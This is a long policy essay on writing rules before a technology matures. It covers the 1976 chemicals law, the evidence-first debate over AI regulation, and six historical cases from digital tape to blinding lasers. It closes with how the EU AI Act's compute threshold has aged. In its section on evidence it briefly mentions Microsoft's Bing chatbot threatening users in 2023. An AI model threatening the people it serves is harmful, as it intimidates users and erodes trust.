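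Even a thorough reform takes a long time to work. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the EPA had missed most of its review deadlines since 2016. In September 2026 the appeals court that had rejected the asbestos ban also threw out the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. In *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson (2026) expects the ruling to affect the whole programme. The act's fee provisions are now due for renewal, but in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) doubts that the outgoing Congress will make more substantive changes.

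Congress may still have been right to pass the act in 1976. The EPA used it to ban chlorofluorocarbons as aerosol propellants in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Without the act, Congress might have passed a stronger law in 1980, or none for a generation. Part of the trouble was how much the act required the EPA to prove, and a later law with the same requirements would have had the same problem. An AI law would repeat the mistake, whenever it was passed, if it let inspectors into a company only after the government had shown that the company's model was dangerous.

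Some flawed laws get repaired. *Enacting Forward-Looking Policy in a Democracy* (Fehsenfeld, 2021) compares four attempts to get long-term policies through Congress and recommends passing a law when both parties will support it and fixing it later. Its model is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which Congress has amended several times with votes from both parties. By contrast, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had only three Republican votes in the Senate, and within eight years the Trump administration had weakened it through new regulations and by appointing officials hostile to it. Four cases can't establish a rule, and the Toxic Substances Control Act fits the recommendation poorly, because Congress left its central flaw in place for forty years. A team that accepts a weak clause in the hope of improving it should ask who will want to reopen the law, and when. An expiry date, like the one Congress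 put on the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers, forces lawmakers to decide by a set time whether to renew the law.

### Early burdens and early warnings

A law aimed at future risks also has a political problem in its first few years. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argues that the costs of such laws arrive before the benefits. Companies have to file reports and hire compliance staff at once, but the benefit is avoiding a disaster years later, so nobody's life gets noticeably better in the meantime. Opponents also learn to work together. Leicht's example is SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its critics kept opposing it even after its sponsors made concessions, and Leicht expected them to organise faster the next time.

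A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a disclosure law that leaves out the most contested parts of the earlier bill. The fight over SB 1047 may have made a milder bill look reasonable, or it may have kept California from passing a stronger one. Leicht would have spent that time building government bodies such as the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, which gained expertise and met little resistance. He concedes that his case for waiting is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents as a warning.

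Leicht also worries that advocates will lose credibility. They usually hedge, but after a few short meetings and a news story, a warning that something might happen by 2026 comes across as a prediction that it will. He says this happened with biological weapons. Safety advocates emphasized the risk that AI would help people make pathogens because politicians could easily picture it. Then evidence appeared that current models gave limited help, and the advocates who had relied on that risk to make their case lost credibility.

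He doesn't name any official who stopped listening or cite a survey, so the damage is hard to confirm. The technical half of his claim was fair when he wrote it. By early 2024, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND had each tested whether access to a language model helped people plan a biological attack or answer questions relevant to one. Neither found a statistically significant advantage over using the internet alone.

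The evidence changed within months of his essay. In April 2025 the biosecurity group SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical problem-solving in virology laboratories, and OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

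A trial published in early 2026 provided evidence to the contrary. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of virology laboratory tasks with either language models or the internet alone. About 5% of the group with models and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference well within chance. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual steps, but not by enough to rule out chance.

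The people who warned in 2023 about AI help with biological weapons were early, and it is still unclear how far they were right. Models can now provide the knowledge they worried about. It is less certain whether that knowledge lets an untrained person succeed in a laboratory, and the best trial used models that companies have since replaced. Lawmakers kept listening, at least in California, where SB 53 explicitly covers this risk. Advocates can limit the damage from a missed date by tying a warning to a test result instead of a year. For example, "When a model beats most virologists on this test, the government should require these safeguards" would still have been a valid warning after 2024.

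### The case against waiting for evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for evidence to avoid the risks of an early warning can prevent that evidence from ever arriving. AI companies hold much of the evidence and decide what to publish. For example, Microsoft fixed its Bing chatbot after it began threatening users in early 2023, but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many of them have worked for the large technology companies or taken their money. There is also no data on a new kind of accident until the first one happens.

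Casper and colleagues add that industries have previously used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare his statement with recent arguments against AI rules.

To avoid this problem, Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as releasing a model with a certain capability. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them register large models, assess risks, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and judged in February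 2025 that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. The 1976 chemicals law shows what happens without such rules, since the EPA could not ask for evidence of risk until it already had some.

The people who want evidence first have good replies. The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks, because the US Surgeon General had concluded in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The doctor who testified in 1965 was asking Congress to disregard strong evidence rather than to wait because there was little. Congress required health warnings on cigarette packs that year anyway. The ozone layer is a better precedent for acting early, since the 1978 ban on aerosol propellants rested on a prediction, but other scientists could check the chemistry behind it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists whom Casper and colleagues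 quote, say that nobody has past data with which to calibrate estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence.

Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants to know the *marginal* risk of AI, the danger it adds to what existing computer systems already make possible, before governments write new rules. That is a reasonable request, and the biology trials measure this risk directly by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet. But the trials are slow. Active Site's participants finished in the summer of 2025, and companies had released stronger models by the time the results came out. A government that waited for a trial of each generation of models would always be regulating the previous generation.

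The evidence-first side's best argument is that mistaken laws may persist. If laws tend to last for decades, a mistaken limit on AI could block useful medicine or software long after everyone knows it is mistaken, and avoiding that may justify a few years of delay. The argument is much weaker against a duty to report incidents, but it still has some force. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering large models "practically negligible", which overlooks how paperwork accumulates and how a company's own risk reports can become evidence against it in court. They would welcome the use of reports in court because it gives companies a reason to be careful, but it also gives companies a reason to oppose the rule.

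The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. In the best-known evidence-first article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence only when policy is "highly committal", and they support a registry and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 had industry ties the article did not list, which is a fair criticism but not a rebuttal of their argument. Bommasani and his co-author Fei-Fei Li then helped write the 2025 expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. The report recommended disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and SB 53 contains all three.

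The remaining dispute is whether to limit training or release before the harm is proven. A team of five can work on reporting and audit rules in 2027 without settling it. Both sides can support those rules, which would supply evidence for the later decision. But if the team believes the dangerous capability is only two years away, gathering evidence first may use up the time in which a limit would have helped.

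### Why governments prepare too little

Governments also tend to neglect preparation even when the evidence for it is good. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) looked to American elections for an explanation. They compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, separating relief, such as payments to farmers after a drought, from preparedness, such as flood barriers. To avoid mistaking lasting differences between counties for effects of spending, they compared each county with itself over time and controlled for national swings.

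Raising disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly $27,000 per additional vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Politicians responded accordingly, and from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

This served the public poorly. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms cut damage in the next term by about 0.1%. Because damage averaged $47 billion a term and preparedness spending was far smaller, $1 of preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single term. The total rises to about $15 when later terms are included, assuming a 4% interest rate and a 6% annual loss of effectiveness.

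The popular $15 figure deserves some caution. It is an average over projects the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would probably return less. The statistical uncertainty is also wide. Based on their standard error, the single-term return ranges from about $1.60 to $13 for each dollar spent, so even the low end exceeds the cost.

Later research questions whether voters are to blame. Work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, found that voters want more money for both preparedness and relief, but that legislators are more willing to fund relief. Bechtel and Mannino trace opposition to preparedness to a lack of information about its advantages (described in WashU, 2021). These findings can all be true, because people can favour flood barriers without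 basing their vote for president on them. If legislators are misreading their voters, showing them the polling is an easy remedy.

When Healy and Malhotra split the spending further, they found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals. Relief that a whole community shared, such as clearing debris, won no votes either. An emergency plan for AI-run research and an audit law are both shared goods of this kind. The study therefore suggests that votes alone will draw few politicians to either one, and it doesn't show that they will find work on today's policy windows more rewarding than preparatory work. Private funders don't need votes, so they have a reason to pay for the plans that elected officials neglect.

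## What became of rules written before the technology arrived?

A government that prepares for a technology has to write rules for something it has not yet seen. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify interfering. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

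Collingridge did not think control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work, much of which is about ways around it. He recommended choosing technologies that people can correct after a mistake, and keeping several options open so that society doesn't depend on one. Many small power stations, for example, make it easier to change course than a few huge ones. Genus and Stirling add that experience with similar decisions can help a government avoid big mistakes even when it knows little about the technology in question.

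Later experience suggests that the dilemma is real but less severe than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, points out that a new technology often brings familiar risks. For example, a new factory process may release a pollutant that chemists already know well, so regulators can judge the danger without fully understanding the process itself. Aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse, but a limited number of expert organisations run them, and engineers can build in several layers of protection.

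The six rules below are a more direct test. In each case, legislators or diplomats tried to settle the rules while the technology was young or not yet used at scale.

### Digital tape and the home computer

In 1987 Sony introduced the Digital Audio Tape recorder. Copying a cassette onto another cassette reduced the sound quality, which limited how far home copies could spread, but digital copies were perfect, even when made from other copies. Record companies feared for their sales and electronics companies feared lawsuits. By 1991 the two industries had reached a deal, which Congress turned into the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992.

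The Act required digital recorders to include a system that let people copy an original recording but not the copy. Manufacturers also had to pay 2% of each recorder's price (minimum $1, maximum $8) into a fund for record companies, music publishers, songwriters and performers. In exchange, manufacturers and consumers gained immunity from copyright suits over noncommercial home recording.

Digital tape never became popular with consumers, who turned to recordable CDs and then to computers. Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) describes how this shift undermined the levy. Standalone CD recorders accepted only special "music" discs, whose price included the royalty, but computers accepted ordinary data discs, which were physically the same. Five music discs cost about as much as fifty data discs, according to a personal recollection in the article.

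Then Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, an early portable MP3 player. The record companies sued because it had no copy control and its maker paid no royalty. They lost in a federal appeals court. Judge O'Scannlain (1999) explained in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* that the Act covered machines that copied from objects containing "only sounds", and the Rio copied from a computer's hard drive, which also contains programs. The lower court had worried that this reading would make the Act ineffective, since anyone could avoid it by passing music through a computer. O'Scannlain conceded that the lower court might be right, but wrote that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole."

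Personal computers had been on sale for more than a decade when Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, and Congress discussed them at length. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) nevertheless uses the Act as its example of a failed attempt to regulate ahead of a technology, and says that the arrival of the personal computer made the Act mostly obsolete almost at once. Authors Alliance similarly concludes that Congress "didn't do its homework." In *Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies v. DENSO International America* (2020), a case about hard drives in cars, Judge Edwards traces two features of the Act to talks with the computer industry. Congress covered only devices whose recording function was primarily for copying music, and it replaced a broad term for recordings with the narrow "only sounds" definition. The computer industry said it would have fought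 the bill "vigorously" if it had covered computers.

Congress therefore knew that computers could copy music and exempted them, at least partly to get the bill passed. It probably misjudged how soon copying by computer would matter. A single CD held as much data as hundreds of floppy discs, and downloading one song took hours. Compression then shrank music files to about a twelfth of their size. Better forecasting might have made Congress more worried about the exemption, but the industry would still have wanted it.

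The royalty fund held more than $5 million in 2000 and had paid out everything by 2015. The immunity for home recording is still law. The ban on bypassing copy controls also outlasted digital tape, because Congress adopted a broader version in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998.

Waiting for the technology to arrive would have had drawbacks too. Rosenblatt and Singer (2026), in *How Long Does It Take for Copyright Law to Catch Up*, timed the legal response to six music technologies, from phonograph records to sites where users upload their own material. They measured from when a technology was ready for the mass market to the last important legal development. The fastest case took eight years.

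### Utah's digital signatures

On March 9, 1995, Utah became the first American state with a digital signature law. A person makes a digital signature by running a calculation on a document with a secret number, called a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the document and whether the text has changed since. But a forger can publish a key under someone else's name, so Utah chose to license companies, called certification authorities, to check people's identities and vouch for their keys.

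Officials expected a busy market in digital signature keys. George Danielson, the state's digital signature coordinator, predicted in Government Technology's *Digital Signature Law Inked* that national banks would certify keys for the largest transactions, while a corner body shop might supply a key good for a $250 purchase from the Sears catalogue. The state courts hoped to issue search warrants electronically.

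Other states began to copy Utah's law before anyone knew whether it worked. Biddle (1996), in *Misplaced Priorities*, counted more than ten states developing similar legislation and warned them about Utah's approach to liability. Users of digital signatures faced potentially unlimited losses, while the law effectively capped what a certification authority would have to pay. Utah had also endorsed a technical standard for certificates, X.509, by name. According to FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation*, later laws dropped the name but kept the model.

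The market never developed, because shoppers were content to type a card number into a secure website, which didn't require them to have a key of their own. In 2000 Utah adopted a much simpler rule that a signature can't be denied legal effect solely because it is electronic (Utah Legislature, *Legal recognition of electronic records, electronic signatures, and electronic contracts*, 2000). Congress passed a similar federal law the same year. National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* attributes the 1995 law's downfall to its conflict with these neutral rules and to the technology's failure to catch on in the state.

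Utah's digital signature law was not in use by December 2005, when the blog post *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* (2005) discussed a plan to repeal it. The post suggested that digital signatures could still work if Utah issued one with every driving licence. The governor signed the repeal in March 2006. Removing the law took some effort because other parts of Utah's code referred to it. As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20* repealed 29 sections and amended 12 others, including parts of the laws on controlled drugs and identity fraud.

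Utah had picked a successful technology, as web browsers now use X.509 certificates constantly to check that a website is genuine. But the state was wrong about who would need certificates, since websites adopted them and ordinary people signing contracts did not. Even a correct forecast that public-key cryptography would become essential to online commerce would have been a poor basis for this law.

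### Electronic money in Europe

In the mid-1990s European banks began testing chip cards that stored money and were meant to replace coins. One such card, Mondex, began a trial in the English town of Swindon in 1995. The European Union wanted common rules before the cards spread, and adopted a directive on electronic money in September 2000.

The directive defined electronic money as value "stored on an electronic device" that businesses other than the issuer would accept. An issuer that was not a bank needed €1 million in starting capital and could do almost no other business. Customers had the right to exchange their electronic money for ordinary money at face value.

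These chip cards remained a niche product in most of Europe. People instead paid online from accounts held on a company's servers, such as PayPal's, and bought ringtones with prepaid phone credit. Regulators had to decide whether value held on a remote server counted as stored on an "electronic device". Phone companies were an even more awkward case because, if their credit was electronic money, the directive's limits on other business made little sense for companies whose main business was running a phone network.

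Few companies wanted a licence on these terms, and by 2008 only a couple of dozen held a full one. The European Commission concluded that parts of the directive had held the market back. The replacement directive, adopted in September 2009, cut the required starting capital to €350,000 and let issuers run other businesses. Its new definition covers value stored electronically, whether on a card or a server. The drafters deliberately made it wide enough to include products that did not exist yet.

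The licensing system and the right to redeem at face value survived the change. The new definition also proved useful for digital tokens that track a single official currency, which its drafters were unlikely to have had in mind. The EU needed a further law to regulate crypto-assets in 2023, but legislators could build on the existing category by classing these tokens as electronic money.

The 2000 directive required the Commission to review it, with a report due in 2005. This put revision on the agenda without a scandal or a campaign, although the replacement took another four years.

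### Embryos, and a sheep

The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation, Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978. Four years later the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for fertility treatment and embryo research. The committee reported in 1984, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. By then fertility treatment was established, but most of the research that the Act would govern had not yet been done.

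The Act forbids researchers from keeping an embryo once the "primitive streak", the first sign of the body's layout, has appeared. It treats this as happening no later than 14 days after the egg and sperm are mixed. It also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses and inspects clinics and laboratories.

The Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". In 1996 scientists near Edinburgh produced Dolly the sheep without fertilisation, by placing the nucleus of an adult cell in an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. The Act arguably did not apply to a human embryo made this way.

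Parliament foresaw the danger of cloning in 1990 and banned one technique, replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo. The ban did not cover the technique later used to create Dolly the sheep, which replaced the nucleus of an egg.

A campaign group, the ProLife Alliance, took the question to court. In November 2001 the High Court agreed that the Act did not cover embryos made by the Dolly technique, which meant that human cloning was unregulated. Within three weeks Parliament passed an emergency law that made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in January 2002, and the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld the reversal in March 2003. The judges reasoned that Parliament had meant to protect live human embryos outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation because it knew of no other way to make one. Parliament rewrote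 its definition of an embryo in 2008.

In other areas the Act adapted without a crisis. It let ministers add to the list of permitted research purposes with Parliament's approval, and in 2001 they used this power to allow more research on embryonic stem cells. The 2008 amendments included a power to permit mitochondrial donation, which uses part of a second woman's egg to prevent some inherited diseases. The technique was not yet ready for patients. Parliament approved its use in 2015, and in July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight children had been born using it.

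The 14-day limit has lasted the longest, but for about the first 25 years it didn't restrict researchers, because no laboratory could keep a human embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. The Authority has since backed extending it to 28 days. Scientists can also now build embryo-like structures from stem cells, which again raises the question of what counts as an embryo.

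### Mining the deep seabed

In the 1970s many diplomats and mining companies expected a rush to mine the deep ocean floor for nodules, potato-sized lumps rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Poorer countries feared that a few rich ones would take everything. After nine years of negotiation, the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the international seabed the common heritage of mankind and created an International Seabed Authority to manage them.

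The Convention regulated in great detail an industry that did not exist. The Authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private applicant had to propose two sites of equal value and let the Authority keep one. Miners could be made to sell their technology to the Enterprise. Production limits protected countries that mined the same metals on land.

President Reagan refused to sign, and most other industrial countries stayed out. Metal prices fell, and the mining rush never started. By the early 1990s the treaty had almost enough members to take effect but lacked the countries most likely to pay for it or to mine. A new agreement in 1994 removed the compulsory sale of technology and the production limits, and put off the Enterprise until it could work through joint ventures. It kept the common heritage principle, the reserved sites and the Authority.

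The 1994 agreement also contains a *conditional rule*, meaning a rule adopted in advance whose duties begin only when a stated capability or event is observed. When a member country gives notice that a company it sponsors intends to apply to mine, the Authority has two years to finish its mining regulations. Nauru's notice in 2021 started this period as intended, but the rule could not make the member countries agree. The deadline passed in July 2023, and the Authority still had no mining regulations at the start of 2026. By then it had issued about 30 exploration contracts, but nobody had started commercial mining.

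The most serious challenge to the Authority comes from another early law. In 1980 Congress passed a law that let the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a federal agency, license American companies to mine the international seabed until a treaty took effect for the United States. The country never joined the Convention, and the law was little used for 45 years. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to speed up permits, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. In January 2026 the agency issued a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and mining rights together. Many other governments regard mining without the Authority's approval as illegal. Congress meant the 1980 law as a stopgap, but because it was still in force, a president who wanted to act quickly could use it.

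### Lasers that blind

In the late 1980s, Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross began to press for a ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers. By 1995, lasers that could do this were close to practical use. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that was meant to disable optical equipment but could also destroy eyesight, and a Chinese state company was advertising a laser that could damage eyes from more than a kilometre away.

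In October 1995, countries meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol on blinding laser weapons, which took effect in 1998. It prohibits the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. It defines blindness as irreversible vision loss that leaves a person with sight worse than 20/200 using both eyes. Lasers that measure distance, guide weapons or disable sensors remain legal, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident.

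Since then armies have adopted "dazzlers", which temporarily overwhelm a person's sight, and powerful lasers that burn through drones. The protocol permits both. About 110 countries have joined it, and no army is confirmed to have used blinding lasers as a regular weapon.

The protocol has no inspectors and doesn't prohibit countries from developing or making the weapons, so enforcement probably doesn't explain its success. Armies may not have wanted the weapons much. A cheap blinding laser threatens an advanced air force's pilots more than it helps them, and the Pentagon cancelled its rifle laser the same month the protocol was adopted. A ban is easier to agree on and keep when the strongest countries would lose little by it.

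### Technique, outcome and institution

| Rule | How early it came | What its authors expected | What arrived instead | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Home Recording Act, 1992 | Five years after digital tape, six before the Rio | Copying on dedicated recorders | Copying on computers | Immunity for home recording |
| Utah Digital Signature Act, 1995 | At the start of online shopping | Personal keys for signing contracts | Card payments and certificates for websites | Nothing in the Act; a neutral rule replaced it |
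| EU electronic money directive, 2000 | Five years after early card trials | Chip cards in place of coins | Online accounts and phone credit | Licensing and redemption at face value |
| UK embryo law, 1990 | Six years before Dolly | Embryos made by fertilisation | Cloning and embryo models | The Authority and the 14-day limit |
| Seabed mining rules, 1982 | More than 43 years; no commercial mining by 2026 | A mining rush within years | Low metal prices, then a late revival | The Authority and the common heritage principle |
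| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | As the first weapons neared deployment | Cheap blinding weapons for infantry | Dazzlers and anti-drone lasers | The whole ban |

Rules that named a technique became outdated. "Only sounds", X.509, "stored on an electronic device" and "where fertilisation is complete" each described how a technology worked at the time of drafting, and each caused problems within about a decade. The laser protocol also named a technology, but it defined the forbidden weapon mainly by the injury it was designed to cause, and new kinds of laser have not made that definition obsolete.

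The best evidence comes from comparing rules on the same subject. Utah passed laws on the same problem in 1995 and 2000, and only the 2000 law, which was technology-neutral, survived. The EU's second definition of electronic money has already lasted several years longer than its first. But lawmakers had watched the market develop before they wrote the later rules, so those rules may have lasted because they came later, not because they were more general. A legislator who wanted to write a neutral rule in 1995 would not have known exactly what it should be neutral about.

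Rules about outcomes also require someone to decide whether the outcome has occurred. Doctors can measure permanent blindness, but "unreasonable risk" is much more open to argument, and the Toxic Substances Control Act shows how long that argument can take. In the embryo case, judges kept a narrow definition workable by looking at its purpose, but this took 16 months, and the first court had ruled differently.

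A standing body helped in Britain, where the embryo authority could decide individual cases and ministers could extend the law without starting again. The seabed authority is also a standing body, but after three decades it hasn't finished its main task, probably because it depends on agreement among some 170 members with opposed interests, while a British minister needs a majority in Parliament. Rules can also last without a standing body, as the laser ban did with no agency to run it.

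The subject of a rule may matter as much as its wording. *Social Control of Technological Risks* found that regulators do relatively well when the danger comes from scientific research itself, and badly when it depends on how people respond to an innovation. Embryo research takes place in a small number of laboratories that need a licence, whereas home copying took place in millions of homes, and a better definition of a recorder would not have changed that. The article also lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities among the hardest to manage, and AI fits that description well.

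Six cases cannot settle any of this. These cases are well known, and people remember early rules that failed in interesting ways or succeeded unexpectedly more readily than dull ones that worked. Hindsight also makes it easy to call a rule "technique-specific" once the technique has gone. The 14-day limit is very specific, and would probably count as an example of bad drafting if scientists had cultured embryos past day 14 in 1995. A rule can also last without doing any good. Early rules can affect how a technology develops, too. If the EU's capital requirements discouraged companies from issuing electronic money, the directive was partly responsible for the small market of 2008, which its drafters had failed to predict.

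The evidence is still good enough to influence how a team drafts a clause, because the precautions take little effort. A team that wants outside audits of AI developers can state what an audit has to establish, instead of listing the tests that auditors use in 2027. It can add a review date. It can also let an agency update the definition of a covered system, and check whose consent the agency would need to do so. These precautions don't require a correct forecast, though each gives opponents something to bargain over. Congress narrowed the Audio Home Recording Act at a powerful industry's request, and the same could happen to a well-drafted AI clause.

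### Does early regulation depend on prediction?

Winter and Bullock treat the history of technology regulation as a warning, arguing that governments have been "terrible" at predicting technological progress and that rules for poorly understood risks often prove useless or harmful. Such rules are also hard to change. Dickinson (2026) goes further in *Law Proofing the Future*, describing a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT in which a breakthrough provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation. He argues that the resulting laws protect established companies, discourage experiments and replace old legal principles with brittle new rules.

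The six cases give this view a good deal of support. Digital tape, chip cards and personal signature keys never became what legislators expected, and the seabed rush is decades late. Utah's law also fits Dickinson's account of brittle rules displacing general principles. The recording levy fits his point about established companies. Its stated purpose was to help creators, but by Authors Alliance's count, about 38% of the money went to record labels and 17% to music publishers.

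The academic defenders of early action reply that they are exploring possible futures rather than trying to predict one. They call their approach *anticipatory governance*, which *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes as the capacity of institutions to manage a new technology while they can still affect it. In practice, officials work through several possible futures, look for early signs of each, and consult widely about which ones people want. Genus and Stirling describe the same aim in the related field of responsible innovation. On this view, the embryo law succeeded despite its faulty definition, because Britain had an authority, a licensing system and a way to amend the rules when cloning arrived.

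Ojanen and colleagues also surveyed 29 European specialists in AI policy in two rounds in 2024. The specialists agreed that whether AI regulation stays useful will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical details. Their view challenges the EU's confidence in technology-neutral drafting, and anyone who treats the comparison above as a complete guide. But it is a forecast by people who work on such rules, and only two of the 22 answers in the first round and one of the 19 in the second came from industry.

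Avoiding prediction is harder than the defenders suggest. An institution needs a subject, staff with particular skills and some legal powers, and choosing them means guessing which futures are likely enough to justify funding. The seabed authority was built on a guess that was wrong by decades. Winter and Bullock propose building up the government's capacity before imposing heavy rules, and they admit that their proposal also rests on a prediction, that transformative AI may arrive and would have military uses.

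Both camps want governments to gain expertise and keep their options open. They disagree about whether to impose binding limits before the danger is well understood, a question the debate about evidence-based policy left open. Britain did so with its 14-day limit on embryo research, and the countries that met in Vienna did so with blinding lasers. In both cases the limit was narrow, people could tell whether someone had broken it, and at first obeying it meant giving up almost nothing. A limit on training or releasing AI models would cost companies money from the first day, so neither success is a close precedent.

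## How have the AI laws written since 2021 aged?

Problems with the rules on digital tape and electronic money had decades to emerge. The AI laws are only a few years old, but AI changed so much while legislators were writing them that some provisions needed revising before they took effect. Lobbying, elections and slow administration also led to changes in these laws, so a revision doesn't prove that advances in AI had made the original provision outdated.

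### A law about uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the proposal sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants, and light ones on uses with limited risk. A company's duties depended on what its product was for.

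That question has no good answer for a large language model, which can rank applicants, write poems and explain chemistry. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal. The Parliament and the member states then kept the rules on uses and added a chapter on "general-purpose" models before reaching a deal in December 2023.

The new chapter requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The legislators identified these models with a *compute threshold*, an amount of training calculation above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.

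### What a compute threshold measures

Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion), nearly four times the European threshold of 10²⁵. A US executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶, ten times the European one, so Llama 3.1 reached 38% of it.

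After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned an expert report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). It explains why lawmakers like training compute as a measure: a developer can estimate it before training starts, fairly standard methods exist for measuring it, and the operator of a data centre might be able to check the figure. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon is closer to what lawmakers worry about, but nobody can run it until the model exists, which is too late to impose duties on how the company trains it.

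The weakness of a compute threshold is that it stays fixed while training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6 times a year. At that rate, a model would cross a threshold set at ten times the current maximum in about 18 months. The American threshold of 10²⁶ lasted about that long. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to cross it, in February 2025, 16 months after the order.

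Epoch AI also lists 33 models above the European threshold up to about mid-2025, two of them above 10²⁶. Another 22 might belong on the list. In May 2025, the organisation projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. These figures leave out variants that a company makes by training an existing model further, so a regulator that counted every variant would have more models to supervise.

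Even the count for 2025 is partly guesswork. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and it inferred several of the others from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Taken literally, the developer's description of one model, Inflection-2.5, puts it below 10²⁵, but Epoch AI put it at the threshold because it outperformed an earlier model that had used that much compute. Regulators don't have much better information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing regimes rely on companies' own figures and have no independent way to verify them.

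### Should the number go up or down?

The AI Act has a provision for this problem. Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so without a new law. In February 2026, LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. It was still 10²⁵ in September.

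Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to single out the few most advanced models, it has to rise as companies train bigger ones. If it is meant to cover every model that can do something dangerous, it has to fall, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen is no safer once 30 others have caught up with it. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year, the estimate CFG used. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would then take about 4 × 10²⁴ in late 2026, which is below even the European threshold.

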